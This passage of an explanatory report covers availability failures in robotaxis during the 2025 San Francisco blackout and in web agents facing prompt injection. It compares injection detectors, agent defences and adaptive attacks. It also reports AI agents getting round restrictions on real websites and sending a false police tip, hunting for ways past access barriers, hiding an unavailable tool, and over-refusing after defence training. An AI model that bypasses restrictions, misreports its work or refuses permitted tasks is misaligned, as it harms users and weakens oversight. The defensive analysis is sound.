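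The freeway ban also shows that too little caution can make a service less available. Waymo had to stop offering all driverless freeway rides after its cars wrongly kept going in a few cases, even though no one was injured. By comparison, the man in Denver has delayed about 30 cars.

### When a web agent should carry on

Web agents can also be too bold. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but as with the freeways, the failure to stop led to a much larger stop, in this case the suspension of live internet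 access for all of Anthropic's internal evaluations.

Microsoft's draft rule would have had the agent fail those tasks, which seems right when the restriction is genuine, such as a missing permission or a limit set by the user. But if the agent treats any sentence on a page as a restriction, an attacker can easily stop it by adding one. To make the agent respect genuine restrictions and ignore planted ones, a developer has to make its response depend on who set the limit. A general instruction to be more careful or more persistent doesn't do that.

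The choice is starkest when a guardrail doesn't answer in time and must fail open or fail closed. Zhou and colleagues studied overloaded guardrails in June 2026 and found that failing open lets unsafe actions through, while failing closed denies service to legitimate users.

The stopping rule suggests deciding separately for each action. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a blocked step costs the user $2. If the agent is looking up a shop's opening hours and the worst outcome is a wasted trip costing $1, it should continue even if something is certainly wrong. If it is about to pay $500 to a stranger, it should stop if p is above 1 in 250.

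Whether a missing answer raises p above 1 in 250 depends on why the answer is missing. If the cause is nearly always a slow server, p might be 1 in 1,000, and letting the payment through would look reasonable. But if attackers can stop the check from answering, a missing answer is evidence of an attack. If one in 20 unanswered checks on a payment came from an attack, letting all those payments through would cost $25 each on average, against $2 for blocking. Letting payments through when the check doesn't answer also gives attackers a reason to block more answers. Estimates of p from months with few attacks are therefore a poor guide to whether a payment should go through when the check doesn't answer.

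For most agents, this points to failing closed on payments, public posts, deletions and anything that sends private data, and failing open on steps that only read public information. Ordinary software should sort actions into these two groups, because a model that has just read a hostile page may label a payment as harmless. Blocking a payment delays the user by a minute if the agent saves the filled shopping basket and asks for approval, but the user has to start again if the agent discards the session.

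## Getting stopped vehicles moving again

A stopped driverless car, like a blocked payment, can delay its user by a minute or most of an hour, depending on how recovery works. The steps for a car usually come in roughly the same order. Its software detects that the car is stuck, looks for another route and then asks remote staff for advice. If that doesn't help, the car pulls over where possible and waits for a field crew or the police.

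On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put hundreds of Waymo's cars through this process. A fire at an electricity substation had cut the power, and many traffic lights went dark. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for confirmation that it was safe to go. Nobody had tampered with anything, but an attacker who made many cars need confirmation at once would put the same load on the company's staff.

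### What can fail at each step

Detecting that a car is stuck is hard because a car waiting in traffic is also standing still. If the software takes too long to distinguish the two, remote staff receive no request for help while the car remains stuck. If it requests help too readily, they have to deal with jams that would have cleared anyway. Even afterwards, it can be unclear whether a car needed help. The California Public Utilities Commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) objected that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop.

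Rerouting fails when the car has no room to turn, and sometimes another car from the same fleet is in the way. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others in pictures from the blackout. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

Remote assistance has more ways to fail. The link can drop, the staff can be too busy, or the car's driving system, which makes the final decision, can reject every suggestion. All three failures look the same to a bystander. To tell them apart, an operator has to record when each request arrived, when someone answered and what the car did next.

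Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven operators by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The report also raises concerns about connection delays, which average 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American staff and 250 for its staff in the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second matters if someone is steering the car remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 mph, but hardly matters for a question about a dark traffic light, where the car may wait minutes for a person to become free.

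Several operators told the senator's office that if a car can't reach their staff in time, it is designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side. During the blackout, some of Waymo's cars stayed at the intersection instead. Waymo said in its filing that the cars wait until an assistant deals with their request, so in effect they failed closed.

Smith writes that a car should arguably count as level 3 on SAE International's scale of automation, rather than level 4, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Level 3 relies on a person as backup, unlike level 4. What the car does when nobody answers its request for help matters more than its level. If it had a time limit on waiting, it could pull over while it still had room.

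The last resort is a person at the scene. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who find a driverless car in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the remote staff cannot reposition the car, they may release it for the firefighters to move. At Waymo, only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. This last resort fails when nobody answers the phone or the crew is too far away, and the city then receives repeated calls about the same car.

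### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Most of the known times come from Waymo's filing and the city's reply, which the transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports the electricity company's figures, including the roughly 130,000 customers without power.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark traffic lights detected | Waymo |
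| 1:09 p.m. | Significant outage begins | Smart Cities Dive |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatch of an ambulance that a stopped Waymo will delay by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
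| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars | SFMTA |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally send a person a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog kept some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was much smaller.

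The company was slower to say how many cars had stopped. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a conference with the commission on 9 January, the company acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

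At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo has not published how long they lasted, so the true total could be many times higher. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. The cars made most crossings without a long stop, but the stops that did happen were enough to cause serious trouble.

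The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One vehicle from Muni, the city's transit system, was stuck for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had also raised the number of 911 calls by about 40%, so dispatchers were on hold at an unusually busy time.

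The two accounts differ on some details. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters had to move one at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers began calling the hotline at around 3 p.m. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents and believes it missed others. City staff had more urgent work than record-keeping, so the city's figures are probably too low.

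#### Was it the cars or the company?

Early on, experts told Axios that a loss of cellular service might have cut the cars off from their remote staff (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's explanation makes this less likely to be the main cause, because a backlog can build up only if requests are getting through, though some cars may have lost contact.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having issues. Smith suspected that the company had poor systems for sorting and assigning requests and treated each car as independent rather than as part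 of a larger system. If two cars block each other, staff may have to free them in a particular order, and an assistant who sees only one car's question can't work out that order.

Waymo's own timeline supports much of this. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and the reports of stuck cars peaked after that. Koopman's standard is too strict if taken literally, because suspending service whenever a few cars got stuck would make denial of service even easier. A better trigger for suspending service is a queue of requests that keeps growing.

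### How the queue gets out of hand

The arithmetic of queues explains why a service can run smoothly for months and then fail within half an hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute. Together they clear 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by:

60 − 40 = 20 requests a minute

After 30 minutes, 600 cars are waiting. A new request then has to wait:

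600 / 40 = 15 minutes

If arrivals drop to 20 a minute when the surge ends, the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and takes another half hour to clear. Acting early helps a great deal, because ten minutes into the surge the queue is only 200 long and the wait is five minutes.

The example is optimistic because it assumes that each answer frees one car. If the car in front is still waiting, a car that has received its answer can't move and may need to request help again. Smith warns that a badly managed queue can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

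On a normal day, 40 assistants who together clear 40 requests a minute could be enough. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 sends one request every 100 minutes on average, for a total of 30 a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests per minute has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5, and is between 19 and 41 about 95% of the time. The assistants would rarely fall behind for long. But if one event makes 800 of the cars ask for help within the same ten minutes, it adds 80 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can clear.

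An operator therefore has to plan for correlated stops, in which many cars stop for the same reason. Staffing for the average, even with a margin for bad luck, leaves it unprepared for them. The man in Denver who boxes in one car at a time adds almost nothing to the queue, but a power cut adds many cars at once, and so could any scene that confuses every car that meets it.

The real staffing figures are only partly known. Waymo had roughly 70 assistants on duty in February 2026, split about evenly between the United States and the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If 70 assistants had helped only the 829 cars in the blackout area, each would have had about 12. Nobody has published how many were on duty that evening. All seven operators refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their staff intervene,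 so outsiders cannot calculate the normal load either.

### Cutting the number of requests

Reducing the number of requests can deal with the queue as well as hiring more staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on most days. In the example, if half the cars could decide what to do without sending a request, requests would drop from 60 a minute to 30 and no lasting queue would form.

Waymo's main change, in place by the end of January 2026, lets it mark a region as having a blackout. This gives cars there more context and reduces their requests for remote assistance. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's director of product management told a city hearing on 2 March that cars at dark traffic lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

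That removes a second check by the assistants. Its value depends on how often they said no, a figure Waymo has not published.

Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so it can act sooner. Both changes are tailored to power cuts, and the next surge may have another cause. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that dozens of Waymos stalled in the gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that crews had to tow several that had run out of charge. Knowing about a blackout wouldn't have helped a car with an empty battery, though those stalls don't show that the fix for dark signals failed. An alert on the total number of waiting requests would cover more cases.

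Answering the most urgent requests first helps even when the queue is long. If three of the 60 requests arriving each minute come from cars blocking an ambulance or a fire station, assistants who take those first can answer them almost at once, instead of after 15 minutes. Waymo told the hearing it was creating such a system for operational problems. Identifying the urgent cars is the hard part, because a car may not detect an ambulance stuck three vehicles behind it. A fire dispatcher would know about the ambulance, so a call to the hotline should move that car to the front of the queue.

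### Managing the fleet as a whole

Other cars need to stay away from a blocked street until someone clears it. An operator can keep them out from its control room by closing the street on the fleet's map after the first car or two get stuck. The rest lose a minute or two on a detour, and the crew has fewer cars to move. Waymo's blackout marking is a step towards this because it gives the whole fleet information about an area, but it changes how cars drive there and doesn't necessarily keep them out.

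Advising a car won't make the people blocking it leave, so a stop caused by people needs a different response from one caused by the road. If software or staff recognise within seconds that a person caused the stop, they can speak to the passenger and send a crew or call the police instead of trying one route after another. The cameras should usually capture enough to show that a person was responsible, but road workers also place cones, and a system that mistook the workers for vandals would waste police time. No operator appears to have announced a system that distinguishes the two kinds of stop.

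No driverless-car company appears to have announced a limit on orders to one place. Waymo received 50 orders for a dead-end street in 2025 and switched off nearby rides only after the cars had come and gone. A standing limit would have to allow for concerts and football matches, where a hundred orders from one block can be genuine. Spreading the pickups over several streets would serve those customers better than refusing them.

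First responders already have some access. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 of them, but the blackout showed that training is little use if they are left on hold when they call the hotline. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers had made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. At the March hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relies too much on first responders to remove its cars.

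| Measure | Announced by | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing dark signals without confirmation in a regional outage | Waymo | None |
| Alert when requests about dark signals surge | Waymo | None |
| Sorting problems by urgency | Waymo | None |
| Pulling over when remote staff can't be reached | Several operators, including Waymo | None |
| Low-speed remote driving by staff | Tesla | None |
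| Recognising stops caused by people | – | – |
| Limiting orders to one place | – | – |

Waymo may dominate this table partly because it failed publicly and had to answer for it. Elon Musk said the blackout didn't affect Tesla's robotaxis, but Smart Cities Dive notes that those cars had human drivers on board. It was unclear whether the outage affected Zoox, which ran a small invitation-only service in the city.

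No one has published a before-and-after comparison for any of these measures. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Measuring how long the cars wait for answers and how long they block lanes during the next large outage would show whether the changes work.

### California's operating rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, and several read like a response to the blackout, although the state had begun drafting them before it. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from 1 July 2026 companies that deploy ordinary-sized driverless vehicles must certify that:

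- staff who know the vehicle's situation answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds;
- an emergency official near the car can reach staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device;
- staff can immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
- the company orders its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message.

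A 53-minute call spent mostly on hold would break the first of these. The last is weaker than it looks because it sets a deadline for the company's order but not for the cars to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires any car already inside the zone to leave, but a stuck car can't. On the evening of the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:43 dispatchers were calling Waymo about a car completely blocking the avenue, and ten minutes later one of them was still on hold.

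California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets rules for remote staff, which also apply to commercial services. Remote assistants need a valid driver's licence and training for each type of request they handle. They must also be able to immobilise a car and help an official get it moved. Waymo may have had to give its assistants more powers to comply, if previously only its American response team could move a stopped car.

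The section on assistants sets no minimum number of staff and no deadline for answering a car. It only requires a company to describe how it decides how many assistants it needs. A fixed ratio of assistants to cars would be a crude rule, since a fleet that rarely needs help can have fewer assistants. But the 30-second limits protect firefighters and police, and a car with a passenger inside can still wait indefinitely at a dark junction.

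Companies must also use a redundant communications network and report immobilised vehicles every quarter. Those reports may omit most of the relevant stops. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) ties the definition of an immobilisation to manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away. If companies apply the definition that way, they would report about 63 of the stops from the blackout and leave out the other 1,530 or so.

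The department can respond to problems by cutting a company's fleet, area or hours. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, said companies should need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show beforehand that they can handle a large-scale failure. San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for exercises to test them. Without stopping any cars, an exercise could send several hundred simulated requests to the remote staff within a few minutes and measure how long they take to answer the last one.

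## Keeping a web agent working on hostile pages

When a hostile page stops a web agent, the task resumes only if the builder planned for the interruption or the user notices. To compare the available defences, builders need to know what share of attacks each one prevents and what share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with that defence on.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one defence blocks 99% of attacks and lets the agent finish 60% of its tasks, while another blocks 95% and lets it finish 90%. For an agent that compares hotel prices, the second is probably better, because a wrong price does little harm and an agent that fails to finish 40% of its tasks isn't much use. For an agent that pays invoices, the first defence's extra protection may be worth the unfinished tasks.

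### Keeping page content out of the plan

The strictest designs stop page text from reaching the planner, the model that chooses the agent's steps. The best known is CaMeL (2025), which *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) summarizes as keeping untrusted data out of the planner.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request but no page content, and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return values such as a date or a price. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks before each action whether the rules allow that action to use those values. If the user asks the agent to read an invoice and pay the supplier, a comment beside the invoice can't add a second payment, because the plan was complete before any model read the comment.

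This also partly protects availability. Text claiming that the task is finished can't make the planning model stop early, because that model never reads it. But the reading model still has to find the invoice total on a page that a stranger may have altered. It might return a wrong total, refuse to read the page or report that there is no total. In each case, the supplier doesn't get the right payment, even though the attacker hasn't hijacked the agent.

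Separation is harder on the open web than in an office system with fixed functions, because a planner can't decide which button to click on a page it has never seen. A builder can let the planner see the site's own menus and form labels but not readers' comments, or limit it to a few actions chosen from the user's request. Each concession makes the agent more flexible but lets some page content influence its decisions. Separation is hardest when the request is open-ended. If the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the plan has to depend on the email.

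Milder designs let one model control the agent and help it distinguish instructions from data. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Other developers train the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads.

Such training can make a model refuse harmless work. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) gave specially trained models two harmless tasks in a row. The refusal rate for the second task was often above 50%, and in some cases as high as 90%, although the models handled the same task correctly on its own. They had apparently learned that attacks tend to come late in the text.

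The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Text ordering a wrong action | Text telling the agent to give up | False or missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner never reads the page | Can't add actions to the plan | Can't reach the planner, but may stop the reader | Task fails or gives a wrong result |
| Marking untrusted text, or training the model | Helps if the model ignores the text | Helps if the model ignores the text | No help |
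| Injection detector | Removes what it recognises | Removes what it recognises | No help, and false alarms remove good data |
| User approval before an action | User can refuse | No help | User may notice |

None of these designs supplies data that is missing from the page. The agent needs another source for that data, such as the supplier's own copy of the invoice.

### Injection detectors and their false alarms

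An injection detector is a small model that screens text before the agent reads it. Builders like detectors because they can add one without changing the agent. To measure how much legitimate work detectors block, Liu replayed the correct steps for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work for a shop and an airline. The replay involved no language model and no planted text, so every alarm was false. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any text the task needed.

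| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | Harmless τ-bench tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

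The figures for blocked tasks use each detector's default setting. For the figures on injections caught, Liu adjusted each detector to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless texts.

The detectors that blocked the least legitimate work also caught the most attacks, so a builder can reduce false alarms and catch more attacks by switching detectors. In one of the worst false alarms, PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack, with maximum confidence.

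Published scores are a poor guide to choosing a detector. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in an older benchmark, BIPIA, but its training data included more than a thousand examples from that benchmark. ProtectAI v2 raised false alarms on 0.5% of ordinary web pages but on 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results, which are lists and records rather than prose. Liu therefore advises testing a detector on the agent's own inputs. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but detection rates were less consistent between the two.

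These results don't measure how well detectors catch text meant to stop the agent, because AgentDojo's attacks have other goals. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a detector would evade it more often.

#### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A lot of harmless text looks like an injection. Software manuals tell readers to run commands, and articles about prompt injection quote examples. The NotInject benchmark collects harmless text containing words typical of attacks, because a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text can seem effective even if it blocks too much harmless text (*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, 2026).

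*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* found that adding a single word common in attacks to harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, while comparable neutral words did not. On the hardest set of examples in *PromptSleuth* (2025), defences based on prompt templates flagged 83–90% of harmless prompts and still missed 31–38% of attacks. The layered defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flagged only 5.7% of harmless documents, and those were mostly technical documentation that contained instructions.

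The best evidence for web pages comes from *BrowseSafe++*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They built 38,675 pairs of pages, most of them around injections found on live websites. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics attract attackers. Of the 16 general models they tested as detectors, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it flagged about one in seven harmless pages.

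#### How small rates add up

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one page can ruin a long task. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pages, the task needs 20 pages, the alarms are independent, and any alarm ends the task. The chance of at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

A third of the tasks fail even without an attacker. Keeping that share to 5% or less would require a detector that raises false alarms on only about 0.26% of pages, or one in 390. The next table applies the same calculation to the rates Chen and colleagues measured on pages supplied as HTML, the code behind a web page.

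| Detector | Harmless pages flagged | 20-page tasks lost, if every alarm ends the task |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.03% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.99% | 99% |

BrowseSafe-Guard's lead is partly explained by its training, since the researchers trained this small detector on their own page pairs. It flagged up to 7.4% of other versions of the same pages. The figures for the large models measure how they perform when a builder uses them as detectors, not how often those companies' own browser agents stop. The harmless pages are copies of pages on which someone had planted an injection, so ordinary pages may set off fewer alarms.

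Real alarms aren't fully independent, because the same kinds of text keep triggering them. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo results, and a task had about 3.5 results on average. If alarms were independent, about 71% of tasks would have hit at least one, but only 59.8% did. The simple formula therefore somewhat overestimates how many tasks hit an alarm, but it is close enough for planning.

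A detector can also fail to give a verdict, as Claude Fable 5.1 did when it refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages. Its false-alarm rate on HTML was 6.5% for the pages it classified, but 23.6% if refusals count as alarms, as they would in software that blocks a page when the detector gives no verdict.

On the live web, attacks are rare enough that false alarms can outnumber real ones. Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that a working browser agent's classifier had flagged over roughly a year, plus others that matched suspicious phrases. They removed duplicates and had three models vote on each remaining page, which confirmed injections on only 58,036. At most about one flagged page in nine held a confirmed injection. The classifier may have been sensitive on purpose, and the vote may have missed some attacks, but an agent that ended its task at each of those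 flags would mostly be stopping on harmless pages.

### Failing without losing the task

An alarm doesn't have to end the task. Suppose an agent is comparing the price of a laptop at five shops, and a customer review on the fourth shop's page sets off the detector. The agent can recover in steps:

1. It removes the review and keeps the rest of the page, including the price.
2. If the price itself is in the suspect passage, it looks for the price elsewhere, for example in the shop's printed catalogue.
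3. It saves the prices it has already found.
4. It tells the user which passage it left out and why.
5. If it still has no price, it asks one specific question, such as whether to leave the fourth shop out of the comparison.

If 2% of pages trigger a false alarm, and one alarm in ten hits something the agent can't replace, the agent has to stop on only 0.2% of pages. A 20-page task then fails about 4% of the time, compared with 33% if every false alarm ended the task.

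An agent can safely continue after an alarm only if the suspect text can no longer influence it. A model that recognises an injection may still obey it. When the 15 models that Chen and colleagues tested on tasks followed an injection, 74% of the cases involved text that the same model had flagged when asked to classify the page. Removing the passage with ordinary software is therefore safer than warning the model about it.

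If the saved record holds the full text of every page, a restart brings the hostile passage back, as happened to the Wikipedia agent. A short list of prices and the addresses they came from is enough for the agent to continue, and it leaves less room for hostile text.

A blocked agent shouldn't always try another source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and fails if it looks for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. An agent may look up a public price elsewhere, but it shouldn't look for another way into a file that its user has no right to open. Builders have to write that distinction into the recovery rules, or the agent will treat every access restriction as an attack.

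A blocked agent may not report the problem, and a user who gets a confident answer from it has no reason to check. OpenAI also gave models a task that needed a search tool and made the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final answer 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some models return nothing. In its own tests, the security vendor Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly the same safety score, but Fable 5 gave an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus 4.8 usually described the suspicious text and declined to follow it. Both responses count as resisting the attack, but only the explanation helps the user finish the job.

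### Limits on steps, time and spending

Page text that makes an agent repeat itself, or that stalls its guardrail, does damage for as long as the agent keeps trying. Limiting how long the agent can keep trying bounds that damage. Builders usually need one limit for the whole task and a smaller one for each site, so that a single hostile page can't use up the task's full allowance. With 60 steps for the task and 10 for each site, an agent caught in a loop on one page still has 50 steps left for other sites.

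A step limit that is too tight stops the agent when nothing is wrong. Builders can set the limit from clean runs, for example at twice the number of steps within which 95% of successful tasks finish, and raise it for jobs that are naturally long. The agent also needs a time limit, because a stalled guardrail can take minutes over each step. A spending limit should cover the cost of running the models as well as any purchases. When the agent reaches any of these limits, it should save, report and ask, as it does after an alarm.

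If an agent asks for approval too often, most people will soon approve its requests without reading them. An agent that handles 20 tasks a day and requests three approvals for each interrupts its user 60 times. If the user is asleep, a request stops the task until morning.

OpenAI's agents follow a confirmation policy that requires them to pause for approval before certain actions, including some purchases and messages. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's improvement came mainly from unauthorised payments, which fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI doesn't report how many times the agents interrupted the user, so we can't judge whether the reduction in harm justified the interruptions. Still, a builder using a careful model could reasonably keep approvals for payments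 and drop many of the others.

### What the laboratories publish about their browser agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has the most detailed recent figures for browsing. Testers ran each model ten times in each of 110 simulated situations in which it was certain to encounter an injection, both with the safeguards off and in auto mode. Auto mode screens incoming text for injections and uses a second classifier to block dangerous actions.

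| Model | Attacks that succeeded, safeguards off | Attacks that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

These are strong results, but zero successes in 110 situations is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of situations. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. Adapting attacks can make them much more successful. In Chen and colleagues' tests, which had no such safeguards around the model, the original injections succeeded on 2% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, but attackers succeeded on 31% when they could revise the injections over up to 64 attempts.

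Anthropic has tested its Chrome extension against an attacker that adapts. PYMNTS reports that the attacker succeeded 1% of the time, and describes this as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge in its security post on the Atlas browser, and The Decoder reports that the company has said the problem may never be fully solved.

OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, read email and act without waiting for a request. In one test, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks in each of 100 runs, and no attack succeeded. An attacker that revised a single email after each failure also failed in all 2,638 attempts. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, did not take the risky action, and notified or asked the user.

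When a classifier blocks a request on a sensitive subject, Anthropic's system often has an earlier model answer in place of Fable 5.1. This keeps the session going, but the replacement may be easier to fool. In the browser test with safeguards off, sessions switched to an older model in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published results on prompt injection include utility under attack. The dots received 33,400 harmless emails in that test, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they handled correctly. In Anthropic's browser test, software checks whether the injection succeeded, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the agent completed the user's task.

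The missing figure would not be hard to produce, since both companies already run the agents on realistic work and would only need to check the finished job as well. OpenAI does something close to this for Auto-review, the separate model that approves or blocks a dot's riskier actions. The company reports how many forbidden actions Auto-review catches and how often it denies ordinary requests from employees.

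### A short acceptance test

An evaluator can check an agent in four parts, after writing down the pass marks and configuring every safeguard as users will have it.

1. **Clean tasks.** Run at least 100 typical tasks on harmless pages, and record how many the agent finishes correctly within a deadline that suits the job. With 100 tasks, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way.
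2. **Hostile tasks.** Run the same tasks with hostile text on the pages, and record both the attacks that succeed and the tasks completed. Some of the text must aim to stop or delay the agent, since the usual benchmarks lack this. Leave the data needed for the task intact in most cases. In the rest, remove it and check that the agent says so.
3. **Harmless look-alikes.** Use manuals, security articles and pages with ordinary instructions, in the format the agent actually reads. About 1,200 pages without a single false alarm would support a claimed rate below 0.25%. Count the tasks lost as well as the alarms.
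4. **Recovery time.** Measure the time from the first hostile page until the agent is doing useful work again or the user has a question they can answer. Then restart the agent from its saved record and confirm that the same page doesn't stop it twice.

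## What law and public consent can do

Operators and builders can shorten a stop, but punishing the person who caused it is left to the law, which covers this conduct poorly. Most property offences deal with people who break or take something, and someone who stops a cautious machine usually does neither. The obstacle is often an ordinary object that anyone may own and carry. The machine's software also triggers the stop, so a defendant can blame the company that wrote it.

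The last defence, that the car itself decided to stop, is weaker than it sounds. A taxi driver who brakes for a man standing in the road also decides to stop, but nobody would say the driver caused the delay. The lack of damage is a much bigger obstacle for prosecutors.

### Offences that might apply to vehicles

The details vary by state and country, but the main offences work roughly like this.

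| Offence | What it generally requires | Empty car with a cone on it | Occupied car held by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism or criminal mischief | Damage to property | Seldom fits | Fits only if something breaks |
| Tampering | Improper interference with the vehicle, or with its mechanism | Arguable | Arguable |
| Obstruction | A street that others can't use normally | Fits if the car blocks a lane | Fits if the car blocks a lane |
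| False imprisonment | Holding a person against their will without lawful authority | Doesn't fit | Fits well |

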